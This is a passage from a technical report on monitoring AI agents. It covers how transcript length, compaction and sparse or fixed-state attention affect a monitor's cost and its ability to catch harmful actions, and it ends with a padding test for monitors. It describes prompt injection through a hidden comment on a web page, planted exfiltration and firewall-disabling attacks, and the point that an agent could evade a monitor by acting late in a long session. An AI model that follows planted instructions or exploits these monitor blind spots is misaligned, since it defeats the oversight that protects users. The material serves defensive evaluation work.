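A monitor that rereads the full log at every call no longer costs a constant share of the agent's bill once the agent compacts its history. If compaction holds the agent's context to about W tokens, the ratio of the monitor's total input to the agent's is

t(T + 1)/2W

Dadhich's comparison of a full history with a bounded one also applies to a monitor that rereads the full history at every call while the agent reads only a bounded context. If each call adds 1,000 tokens and the agent's context is limited to 50,000, the monitor reads about twice as much as the agent over 200 calls, ten times as much over 1,000 and 50 times as much over 5,000.

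The monitor could keep up by working from the agent's summaries, but it would lose evidence. Dadhich cites a case in which one compaction reduced 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than with no context. A summary can also disguise where an instruction came from. If the agent compacts its context after reading the supplier's page, the summary might include "still to do: send current contract to supplier", which makes the hidden comment look like part of the agent's own plan.

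Labels can disappear in the same way. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that individual values lose their markers once they enter a model's context, including through summarisation. A safe system must therefore give the summary the strictest combination of labels from everything it replaces, even if the text looks harmless.

To investigate a session after compaction, an operator needs a log outside the agent's context. It should contain:

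- the user's messages, word for word;
- every tool request with its arguments, and every result with its source and time of arrival;
- the labels on each item;
- each summary, with a pointer to the text it replaced;
- the monitor's verdicts and any human approvals.

The agent must not be able to edit this log. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since the text of the example session takes up less than a megabyte. If the agent saves files, the labels also need to outlast the session. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, stores labels in the files' attributes, so they persist across sessions and restarts.

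### What a running record can replace

An operator can also turn the log into a short record that the agent or its monitor reads in place of the full history. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes such a system, built at Salesforce. The software appends each event to a ledger with a fingerprint of the original text, so that later changes are detectable. It then updates a compact record of the goal, recent activity, files used and running totals. This takes very little computation, and the software processed 104 megabytes of transcripts in 0.4 seconds.

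They tested the record on a task in which an agent opens 120 files in sequence. Each file contains a number and the name of the next file, and the agent must report the sum of the numbers.

| What the agent works from | Correct runs | Cost per run | Cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in one block | 8 of 30 | $7.13 | no |
| Full history as a conversation | 0 of 10 | about $1.06 | yes |
| Compact record and last five steps | 30 of 30 | $1.59 | yes |
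| Full history with the agent's own notes | 30 of 30 | $0.97 | yes |

The second row comes from an earlier version of the test that also included simulated tool errors. It shows why cost and accuracy need separate comparisons. The compact record cost less than a quarter as much as the uncached history. It cost about 50% more than the cached history, but the agent got the right answer, which it didn't with the cached history.

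Most of that advantage came from the running total. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp removed the totals but left every number visible, only 4 of 10 runs succeeded. With a fifteen-line script that kept the total and showed the agent its last five steps, all 10 runs succeeded, at $0.67 each. When they changed the task so that the agent had to alternately add and subtract the numbers, all 10 runs with the compact record failed because it kept the wrong total, while 9 of 10 runs with the agent's own notes succeeded. A record designed for one question can therefore be useless for another, as we would expect from the disjointness argument.

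The same record helped a model answer questions about what an agent had done. On 12 real sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.87 with the compact record and 0.48 with the last 100,000 characters of the raw log. With the record, it read about one-fourteenth as many tokens, at less than a fifth of the cost. The gap in scores was largest for questions about the whole session, such as which files the agent had used. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions to match the fields in the record, and none asked whether the agent had done anything harmful. They also did not examine prompt injection, although the record copies facts from tool results and could copy planted text.

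*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a running record designed specifically for monitoring. Before the session, a language model lists what the user's task requires. At each step, it reads the new action, its result and a summary of earlier progress, then fills in a fixed form on whether the step fits the agent's role, serves the goal and rests on evidence. Code converts the answers into scores and adds them to a running total, so several small departures can together trigger an alarm. In one test, an agent had finished setting a computer's volume but kept "confirming" the result, and the monitor raised the alarm two steps after the work was done.

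This monitor uses 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, after a setup of 2,300 to 3,400. At that rate, the example session would take about 720,000 to 940,000 tokens, compared with 20.1 million for rereading the full transcript at every call. The saving disappears in short sessions. The test sessions averaged 7.9 steps, and at 1,000 tokens per step, rereading everything for eight steps would take 36,000 tokens, about the same as the structured monitor used. If the cumulative monitor has a working cache, the structured one becomes cheaper only after about 60 calls. It might also use more tokens per step in longer sessions, if the summary has to grow.

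In tests by He, Wang and Zhang, the two larger models were good at detecting sessions that drifted away from the user's task, with F1 scores above 93% on all three benchmarks. (F1 combines the share of bad sessions caught with the share of alarms that were correct.) Both models left at least 95.8% of harmless sessions unflagged. Detection was much worse when the agent only appeared to make progress or carried on after finishing, with a median F1 of 18.2% across all models and benchmarks. The running total also fades by 15% at each step. A warning sign at call 40 would contribute less than a ten-thousandth of its original value by call 100, so the monitor could connect the supplier's page to the later email only if its summary still mentioned the page.

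### Asking the agent to keep its own record

In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, one instruction to write a note at every step raised the agent's successes from 8 of 30 runs to all 30. If an agent logged its sources and reasons in 50 tokens per call, writing and re-sending the notes for the example session would cost about 80 cents on Opus 5.

An agent that keeps accurate notes in a harmless test can still be unreliable at guarding against attacks. Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, a defence in which the agent's model writes its own list of permitted actions and updates it after each call. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Within the Qwen3 family, the success rate rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, because larger models followed planted instructions more often and their lists did not offset this.

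The agent's notes are more useful for comparison with the external log. If the notes mention one email and the log shows two, the monitor has a reason to reread that part of the session, and it needs only the notes and the tool requests to find the mismatch. A match is much weaker evidence, because an agent that believed the hidden comment might openly write that it had sent the contract because the supplier required it. That note would match the log, so the operator would still need to check the email against what the user asked for.

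## Adjusting the estimate for sparse and linear attention

The attention figures so far assume full attention, in which every new token attends to every earlier one. Several open-weight models released in 2026 use full attention in only some of their layers, and a few no longer use it at all. These designs reduce the computation in a long session, both for an agent and for a monitor that runs on the same kind of model, but they may also cause a model to fail to use text in its context.

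### Sliding windows

The simplest change is to let each token attend only to the most recent ones. *HySparse2* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's MiMo-V2 models do this with a window of 128 tokens. A layer with this window would compare about 26 million pairs of tokens over the example session, instead of 20 billion.

Information can travel further than one window because each layer passes on what the layer below it gathered, but a stack of 40 sliding-window layers still reaches back only about 5,000 tokens. When the agent emails the contract at call 100, the supplier's page is 60,000 tokens back. Developers therefore combine sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, which can attend to every earlier token. The Xiaomi design keeps nine full-attention layers because, according to *HySparse2*, accuracy fell significantly with fewer.

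### DeepSeek Sparse Attention step by step

Sparse attention chooses which earlier tokens to consult by their content instead of their position. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced its version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists three later models from another developer, GLM-5 to GLM-5.2, that use it too. Suppose the agent runs on such a model and is writing the recipient's address at call 100, with about 100,000 tokens in its context. In each layer:

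1. A small component called the indexer computes a few short query vectors for the current token. It already holds one short key for each earlier token.
2. The indexer compares these queries with all 100,000 keys and gives each earlier token a score.
3. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
4. Full attention runs on the keys and values of those 2,048 tokens and ignores the rest.

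The score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

where j runs over the indexer's heads, q(t, j) is the query of head j, k(s) is the earlier token's key, and w(t, j) is a weight that the model computes from the current token. The maximum with zero means that a head with a negative match adds nothing. *IndexCache* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains the indexer. It first learns to imitate the weights that full attention assigns, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The whole model then trains with the selection switched on.

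For a text of n tokens, the main attention now makes about 2,048n comparisons instead of n²/2. But the indexer still has to score every earlier token for every new one, so its work grows quadratically, as *IndexCache* and *ADIndex* (2026) point out. Each score takes little compute because the indexer uses few heads, short vectors and low-precision arithmetic. *IndexCache* puts the compute at an order of magnitude less than the main attention needs.

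Suppose that scoring a token takes exactly a tenth as much computation as attending to it. The indexer then does more work than the attention it serves once the context passes about 20,000 tokens, which happens at call 21 of the example session. Over the whole cached session, the two together take the same computation as 2.4 billion ordinary comparisons, about an eighth of the full-attention figure. In longer sessions, the reduction can approach a factor of ten but never exceed it. The model's other work doesn't shrink, so in a standard model of width 8,192, total arithmetic for the example session falls by a factor of only 2.4.

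Newer designs try to speed up the indexer itself. *IndexCache* reuses one layer's selection in other layers, which is reasonable because neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets. *Multi-layer Indexer* uses the same overlap to run a layer's attention on an earlier layer's selection while the next selection is still being computed. This reduces latency but not computation. *HISA* (2026) searches in stages instead of scoring every token individually. A faster search may miss tokens that a complete search would find, so *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures recall, the share of the complete search's selection that the faster method recovers. The tokens that matter to a monitor may be a single sentence in a long page, and average recall does not show whether the search missed that sentence.

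### Kimi Linear and other hybrids

A fixed-state layer keeps no separate keys and values. It folds each token into a matrix of constant size and then has no further use for the token itself. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a form called Kimi Delta Attention. The matrix W works as a lookup table that returns a value when the layer multiplies it by a key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update for a new token with key k and value v:

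W_new = WD + β(v − WDk)kᵀ

The layer carries this out in four steps:

1. It fades the old matrix, multiplying it by a diagonal matrix D that has a separate fading rate for each component of the key.
2. It looks up the value that the faded matrix returns for the new key.
3. It subtracts this from the token's actual value and writes the difference into the matrix, scaled by β.
4. It reads from the updated matrix with the token's query.

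Writing only the difference lets the layer correct an entry. If the agent reads one price for a product and later a revised one, the new value can replace the old one instead of mixing with it. The separate fading rates let the layer hold some kinds of information longer than others. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared this design with Gated DeltaNet, which is older and has a single fading rate per head. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, the newer design scored 2 to 4 points higher on educational tasks and information extraction.

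An update takes the same amount of arithmetic however long the session has run. For a 128 × 128 matrix, an update takes about as much arithmetic as attending to 220 tokens.

Kimi Linear is a hybrid, with one full-attention layer for every three fixed-state layers. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Kimi Linear's developers found this ratio the best balance of speed and accuracy, and describes the model's cost as mainly linear. That description suits short texts better than long agent sessions, because a quarter of the layers still compare every pair of tokens. The total cost therefore grows quadratically, with a quarter of the usual coefficient. In a model of width 8,192, attention would match the work done with the weights at about 197,000 tokens, almost at the end of the example session, instead of at 49,000.

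Memory follows the same pattern. As *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) explains, only the full-attention layers add to the KV cache. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the dimensions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small hybrid with 24 fixed-state and 8 full-attention layers. Its fixed state takes about 25 megabytes. The KV cache reaches that size after 768 tokens and takes 6.6 gigabytes at 200,000 tokens. If all 32 layers used full attention, the cache would take about 26 gigabytes at that length.

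*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that some recent hybrids combine fixed-state layers with sliding windows instead of full attention, which keeps memory constant at any context length. A monitor using such a model could follow a session indefinitely with the same compute per call, but it would retain information older than the window only in the fixed state.

### How total attention work grows

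The table shows how the work in one layer grows over a session of T calls. The example column assumes the server keeps its saved state between calls.

| Layer design | Everything recomputed | State kept between calls | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | T³ | T² | 20 billion pairs |
| Sliding window, 128 tokens | T² | T | 26 million pairs |
| Sparse, attention to 2,048 selected tokens | T² | T | 410 million pairs |
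| Sparse, indexer | T³, small constant | T², small constant | 20 billion cheap scores |
| Fixed state | T² | T | 200,000 updates, worth about 45 million pairs |
| Hybrid, three fixed-state layers to one full | T³, a quarter of the constant | T², a quarter of the constant | 5 billion pairs, averaged over layers |

None of these designs changes how much text the agent sends, which is still 20.1 million tokens over the example session and still grows with T². The server must still receive that text, tokenise it and match it against the cache, and the customer still pays by the token. The total would fall to 200,000 tokens only if the service stored the session's state and accepted just the new text at each call. That would be easiest for a fixed-state model, whose memory of a session can fit in tens of megabytes.

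For a customer, a new attention design matters only once it lowers list prices. For a provider, it also matters whether the agent and the monitor use the same design. If the agent runs on a sparse model of width 8,192 and a cumulative monitor runs on a full-attention model of the same size, the monitor does about 2.4 times as much arithmetic as the agent over 200 calls and about 4.9 times as much over 800. An operator therefore can't count on monitoring being a constant share of the agent's arithmetic, as it could if both used the same design.

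### What the 2026 models use

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has switched attention designs more than once. Its M1 model of 2025 used linear attention in most layers, but its successor M2.5 returned to full attention. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) compares M2.5 with MiMo-V2-Flash, a sliding-window hybrid. On prompts of 32,000 tokens, M2.5 produced 13 times as much cached data per second of prefill, all of which a provider has to store or move.

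MiniMax then turned to sparse attention for M3, released in June 2026. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes M3 as a 428-billion-parameter model with sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Its indexer selects blocks of tokens instead of single tokens. In tests on a 109-billion-parameter model, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) found that the design reduced attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 at a context of one million tokens. The design matched full attention on most benchmarks but still trailed it in long-context retrieval.

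Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August, combines both approaches. Every three Gated DeltaNet layers are followed by one sparse layer, which replaced full attention late in training. The sparse layer groups the indexer's keys into small blocks before scoring them, so the indexer scans fewer entries. This shortened scan, in a quarter of the layers, is the only quadratic work left in the model.

Sparse attention alone does not save memory, because the server must keep every token's key and value in case a later query selects them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also compresses the stored entries, which reduces the KV cache at one million tokens to about 2% of its size in a common full-attention configuration. V4 selects fewer entries than V3.2 and runs its indexer at even lower precision. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) extends the approach to a 40-layer model with sliding windows in the first two layers and compressed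 sparse attention in the other 38.

Developers have published the designs of all these models. An operator who rents a closed model usually cannot tell which tokens the model can attend to.

### Resuming a fixed-state model

Prompt caching works differently for a fixed-state layer. A KV cache has separate entries for each token, so a server can cut it at any point and continue from there. A fixed state combines the whole text into a single matrix, so the server cannot remove the last thousand tokens and can resume only from a position where it saved a copy. *KVBuffer* (2026) describes Marconi, a system for hybrids that saves these copies at chosen positions. A hybrid needs both a saved state and the matching part of the KV cache, so it resumes from the latest point that has both.

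Saving a copy of Qwen3.5-4B's state after every call of the example session would take 5 gigabytes, not much less than the KV cache of its full-attention layers. Saving one every 20 calls would take a quarter of a gigabyte, but then the server has to go back further whenever the text changes. If the operator deletes the supplier's page after call 100, a full-attention model can in principle reprocess only the 60,000 tokens after it, while a hybrid with a copy from call 20 would have to process 79,000.

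Monitor prompts that end with a question need the same care, because the server must remove the question before it appends the next part of the transcript. With a KV cache, it can delete the question's entries. With a fixed-size state, it has to return to a copy saved just before the question, or to an older copy and reprocess the transcript from there.

A monitor that runs on a different model from the agent normally has to process the transcript itself. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) proposes a translator that predicts, from the first model's cache, what the second model would have stored. For fixed-state layers, the translator can copy the first model's state with a correction, which takes the same amount of compute for any prompt length. If the first model has no such state, the translator predicts each token's inputs to the state updates and runs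 those updates over the whole prompt. This could spare a monitor most of its prefill. However, the monitor would then be working from the agent model's encoding of the transcript, so it would also miss anything that encoding left out.

### Is quadratic work unavoidable?

All of these designs compute something other than full attention. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that no algorithm can compute full attention, even approximately, in much less than quadratic time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. In 2023 Alman and Song reached the same conclusion for approximate attention when the numbers in the queries and keys are large enough, and found a nearly linear-time algorithm for when they are small.

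The hypothesis concerns logical formulas with n true-or-false variables, made up of clauses that must all hold. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a fixed fraction of n, such as 0.99n, for clauses of every fixed length.

The orthogonal vectors problem links formula satisfiability to attention. Given two lists of N vectors made of zeros and ones, the task is to find an orthogonal pair, meaning one vector from each list such that the two never have a one in the same position. A formula with n variables can be turned into this problem by splitting the variables into two halves, each of which has N = 2^(n/2) possible assignments. Each assignment becomes a vector with one position per clause, with a zero if the assignment satisfies the clause and a one if it does not. Two assignments, one from each half, together satisfy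 the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. Comparing all pairs takes about N² = 2ⁿ steps, so an algorithm that took N^1.9 steps would solve the formula in 2^(0.95n).

Attention can compare the two lists of vectors if one list supplies the queries and the other, with its signs reversed, supplies both the keys and the values. The score of a pair is then zero if the vectors are orthogonal and negative otherwise. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that if the scores are scaled up enough, taking the dot product of each output with its original query gives almost exactly that query's highest score. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore find orthogonal vectors quickly.

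In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published algorithms that refute the hypothesis. The algorithms, which their models found, solve formulas with clauses of any fixed length in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) comes with a computer-checked proof. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) gave a simpler argument. The new algorithms have no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

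The lower bounds for attention still hold, but under a different assumption. Huang and Chen point out that the proofs rely on the orthogonal vectors problem, so the bounds hold if that problem needs nearly quadratic time, whether or not the older hypothesis is true. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) also bases its bounds on orthogonal vectors and a related problem about inner products. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for formulas, but nobody has shown the reverse. In *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, Chukhin (2026) confirms that the orthogonal vectors conjecture is still open and proves it for circuits with a fixed number of layers.

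The conjecture also keeps some of its earlier support. Brunner and colleagues note that a version of the hypothesis for clauses of unlimited length remains open. Because the construction above works for clauses of any length, this version still implies that orthogonal vectors are hard to find when the vectors are long enough.

Two other well-known hypotheses failed in the same month. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) shows that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n numbers takes at most about n^1.9992 steps instead of n², and that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in an n-node network takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n below 3. The attention bounds do not depend on either hypothesis, but after these failures it would be unwise to treat any unproved lower bound as permanent.

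Subquadratic algorithms exist for short vectors. Huang and Chen give one that is nearly linear when queries and keys have two or three components, and takes about n^(4/3) steps when they have four or five. The advantage shrinks quickly as the vectors get longer. At 128 components, a common size in language models, the exponent is about 1.97. For 200,000 tokens, that reduces the number of steps by at most a factor of 1.5, and overheads would probably cancel the gain.

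The lower bound on memory rests on no unproved assumption, so no later discovery about algorithms can remove it. If each of n tokens has a value of 0 or 1 and its own key, and different keys barely overlap, then a later query that matches one key strongly enough returns that token's value almost exactly. The model must therefore store at least n bits. Haris and Onak proved a stronger result in 2025, that memory must grow with the number of tokens times the length of their keys. A model with constant memory must therefore give wrong answers about some long texts.

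### What a fixed state forgets

The lookup table in a fixed-state layer fills up quickly. If each key has 128 components, at most 128 keys can be linearly independent, so one matrix can return at most 128 unrelated values exactly. Qwen3.5-4B has 768 such matrices. Even if the model could divide its tokens perfectly among them, they would hold about 98,000 values, half the number of tokens in the example session.

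Beyond that limit, stored values interfere with each other. In the simplest kind of linear attention, which adds every token without fading or correction, looking up one key also returns part of every value whose key overlaps with it. If the keys point in random directions, then after 128 tokens the interference is as strong as the value being looked up, and after 200,000 it is about 40 times as strong.

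Fading reduces interference by losing older text. The supplier's page and the email are 60,000 tokens apart. If a component of the state keeps 99.99% of its strength at each token, about 0.25% of the page's contribution to it remains when the agent sends the email. At 99.999% per token, 55% remains. A model can learn to preserve text that looks important when it arrives, but the hidden comment becomes important to a monitor only when the agent sends the contract.

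Full-attention layers allow a hybrid to recover such details. *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (2026) argues that adding other kinds of layers makes the remaining full-attention layers more critical to quality, because only they can retrieve anything from anywhere in the text. The Xiaomi design fits this view, since it needs nine of them. So does the remaining retrieval gap in MiniMax's sparse model, where the weakness is in selection, not storage. Both results come from general benchmarks, so they don't show how often a monitor would miss a planted instruction.

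A fixed state is a small record, so it suits questions chosen in advance, such as whether the agent is drifting from its task. For other questions, the monitor should reread the relevant passage in the log.

### When agent and monitor select different tokens

With sparse attention, a model may not attend to every passage in its context. At 200,000 tokens, each token can attend to about 1% of the context in a given layer. The selection depends on the current token's query, so an agent writing an email and a monitor answering "is this action safe?" will probably select different passages from the same transcript. The agent may follow an instruction in a hidden comment that the monitor's indexer does not select.

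Running the monitor on the agent's own model would make their selections more alike, but it would also give them the same blind spots. Some difference is useful, as long as the monitor still selects the text it needs. Repeating the user's request next to the action being checked would help, because the request's tokens would steer the selection towards text about the recipient and the contract.

DeepSeek-V3.2's sparse attention gives the same result as full attention when a view has no more than 2,048 tokens, because its selection then includes all of them. A per-message monitor or a scanner that reads one tool result at a time would usually stay within this limit. A cumulative monitor exceeds it at the third call of the example session.

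The selections might be useful as evidence. *HISA* observes that the indexer passes only the set of selected tokens to the attention. A provider could record this set and later check whether any layer selected tokens from the supplier's page while the agent was writing the address. This would take much less compute than rerunning the session, but a complete record is large. With 60 sparse layers and four bytes per position, the record for the example session would take 98 gigabytes, while the session's text fits in one megabyte. Recording only the selections for the 200 tokens that the model writes at call 100 would take 98 megabytes. For routine use, the provider could record only how many selections each call made from each earlier tool result, or about 20,000 numbers for the whole session.

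Such a record could not establish what caused the email. The layer selects 2,048 tokens whether or not they are relevant, and the attention that follows may give most of them almost no weight. The page could also have influenced the email without appearing in the record. The agent may have written "send the current contract to the supplier" in its notes at call 41, and the layers at call 100 may have attended to the note instead of the page. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three-quarters of the layers pass information through a fixed-size state, which does not record where the information came from.

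This use of selection records appears to be untested. Most realistically, they could narrow a search. If the counts show that call 100 drew heavily on the results of calls 40 and 41, an investigator can replay the session from those points first. Customers of closed models would need the provider to supply the counts, since the selections never leave its servers.

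## Testing whether the monitor still notices things in long transcripts

An operator can pay for a monitor that reads every transcript in full and still get poor detection, because language models become less reliable at finding details as their input grows. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models on deliberately simple tasks and found that performance fell with input length, often unevenly. Sparse attention and fixed-state layers can lose text by design, but the decline also occurs in models with full attention.

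### Dangerous actions after 800,000 tokens

Coding agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) built longer tests with both obvious and subtle attacks. For obvious attacks, they took an ordinary Claude Code session and added a malicious command to one of the agent's shell calls. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. For subtle attacks, they used sessions from a benchmark called MonitorBench, in which a coding agent does something dangerous, such as disabling a firewall. They lengthened these by adding ordinary Claude Code sessions before them, or both before and after.

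Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as monitors. Each received the transcript with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to review sessions afterwards, and had to begin its answer with "true" or "false". Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure that rate precisely, so their results are better for comparing one model's performance on transcripts of different lengths than for comparing models with each other.

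When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the subtle attacks, the models missed them 2 to 30 times more often. The multiple alone does not show which monitor is best. A monitor whose miss rate rose thirtyfold must have missed about 3% or less of the attacks on short transcripts, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. A doubling could mean going from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

Detection was worst when the attack was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 tokens before a subtle attack and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended thinking caught only 5% of attacks. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended thinking fell much less. More reasoning usually helped, although it didn't help GPT-5.4 when the padding came only before the attack. No model caught every obvious attack in the long transcripts.

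These positions correspond to different ways of running a monitor. A cumulative monitor that checks at every call always sees the newest action at the end of the transcript, while one that reviews the finished session may have to find an attack in the middle. Martin and Roger found that checking more often improved detection because the monitor could see the attack while it was recent. Frequent checks therefore cost more but improve accuracy somewhat, as well as speed. But even when a monitor checks at every call, the whole earlier session still comes before the newest action in its input.

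### Reminders and extra training

Martin and Roger also inserted a reminder after each tool call, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. This helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. At 30 tokens each, 200 reminders would lengthen the example session by only 3%, and they would not invalidate the cache if they stayed in the same places.

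Training had similar limits. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on contexts of 65,000 tokens. Training on real transcripts with one-line attacks inserted made the model much better at finding similar attacks, but its improvement on the padded MonitorBench sessions was not statistically significant. They also trained it to check invented company records, such as a spending log, against a policy. This helped slightly with one-line attacks but made the model worse on MonitorBench. An operator who tests a monitor only with conspicuous commands could wrongly conclude that a reminder or some training has solved the problem.

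Each attack in these experiments took up only a short part of the transcript. Harm spread over a whole session might be harder to find. Martin and Roger also point out that an agent trying to evade its monitor could improve its chances by waiting until late in the session.

### How long text hides a short passage

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 configurations of guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They surrounded short harmful texts with harmless Wikipedia passages. On average, the guards caught 76% of the harmful texts at 256 words and 25% at about 33,000 words. The share of safe texts they classified correctly fell by only about one percentage point.

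When the researchers instead repeated the harmful text until it filled the same length, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, in which harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input. In six models they examined closely, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five. Hiding the padding from those models raised detection in long texts from 48% to 70%. Detection also fell with padding other than Wikipedia text, by 41 percentage points with real conversations and by 35 with computer code.

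Neutral padding does less damage when a model is told exactly what to find. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested models on looking up a key's value in contexts of 512 to 32,000 tokens. Neutral padding made little difference, but a single statement that gave the same key a different value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. A guard model has a harder task because it must look for anything harmful, which may explain why neutral padding affects it so much more.

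Agent sessions contain a lot of material that competes for a monitor's attention. In a sample of 50 failed runs, human annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found 381 errors, although each run had only one critical error. *TRAJDEBUG* also tested how well seven models could find the critical error, and their average accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Longer runs may contain errors that are harder to recognise, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of length. A test can do so by padding the same case to several lengths.

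### Why an average can hide a failing monitor

Some monitors still perform well on long transcripts. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested seven models on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. The monitor had to decide whether an assistant serving several customers had given one of them a detail from another's records, such as a delivery address. Xu chose the values so that a leaked one looked exactly like a correct one. Monitors that saw only one transcript therefore had no evidence of a leak and scored about 50%, which is chance, at every length.

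The monitor could do better with a second run of the same request, in which another customer's data had changed. If the assistant's answer also changed, it must have depended on that customer's data. With both runs and an instruction to compare the answers, the models averaged 90% on single-turn sessions and 86% at 16 turns. (These are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved.)

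The average score declined smoothly as sessions grew, but no individual model followed that curve. Five models stayed level or improved, by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns. They were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop.

Averaging scores across monitors can make a severe failure in a few look like a mild weakness in all of them. If all seven monitors score 95% on short sessions and two fall to 56% on long ones, the average falls only to 84%. An operator using one of the seven would have either a monitor that still works or one that is almost useless. The guard models differ just as widely. Two of them each caught about 85% of harmful texts at 256 words, but at 33,000 words one caught 69% and the other 0.1%.

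Xu tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on comparing two runs, which is a different task from searching one long transcript. The proportion of two in seven may therefore not apply to other monitors, but each model still needs to be tested separately.

Newer models are generally better with long inputs. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on a range of tasks at lengths up to one million tokens. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were among those that lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and one million tokens, while GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 5.8. But a good general score is weak evidence about monitoring, since Opus 4.6 missed subtle attacks at least twice as often after 800,000 tokens of padding. There seems to be no published monitoring test at that length for Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. Until there is one, operators should assume the effect persists, though perhaps more weakly.

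### A padding test

An operator can measure the effect on a particular monitor in five steps:

1. Collect at least 50 short transcripts with a known harmful action, some obvious and some subtle. Make a clean copy of each without the action.
2. Pad both versions with harmless sessions from the operator's own agents, up to the median, 90th-percentile and longest lengths seen in deployment.
3. Place the case at the end to test a monitor that checks at every call. Place it at the start and in the middle as well to test a review of the finished session.
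4. For each length, set the threshold on a separate group of clean transcripts so that the monitor flags the same share of them, such as 2%.
5. Run the monitor on whole transcripts and on overlapping chunks. Record the misses separately for each model, length and position.

The clean copies are necessary because a monitor can appear to detect faults that don't show in the text it is given. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) showed a model only the user's request and the agent's final reply. The model flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four kinds of fault, although none of these faults changed the reply. The clean versions of those runs had the same request and reply, so the model's apparent detection rate was its false-alarm rate. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean versions from the flag rate on the faulty ones. When told to check each step, the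 same model caught every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

Even with no flags in 100 clean transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. An operator would need about 180 clean transcripts with no flags to show, by the same calculation, that the rate is below 2%.

The monitor should give a score instead of a yes or no, so that the operator can adjust the threshold. Choosing the threshold on the test sessions makes a monitor look better than it is, as happened in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues.

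The padding should include legitimate actions that resemble the harmful ones, such as firewall changes the user requested or emails to outside suppliers. Padding of only file reads would probably make the test too easy. The operator should also check for accidental clues. In an early version of Xu's benchmark, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Two language models had approved the benchmark without detecting this pattern, and fixing it overturned three of Xu's findings. In a padding test, a visible join between two sessions could be a similar clue, so the harmful and clean versions need the same joins.

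A long transcript also gives the monitor more chances to raise an alarm for the wrong reason. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, requires its judge to name the offending call and the rule it broke. If the monitor had to do the same, evaluators could tell whether it found the planted action or flagged something else.

The test is affordable. Suppose an operator places 50 harmful cases and their clean copies at three positions in transcripts of 200,000 tokens, and uses another 200 clean transcripts of the same length to set the threshold. The monitor would read 100 million tokens, which would cost $500 at Claude Opus 5's input price. With transcripts of 800,000 tokens, the test would cost $2,000.

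### Reading in overlapping chunks

If dilution causes most of the misses, a monitor should do better with shorter pieces of text. Chen, Wu and Hu split each text into chunks, had the guard model judge each one separately, and flagged the whole text if any chunk looked unsafe. The table shows the average results for six guard models.

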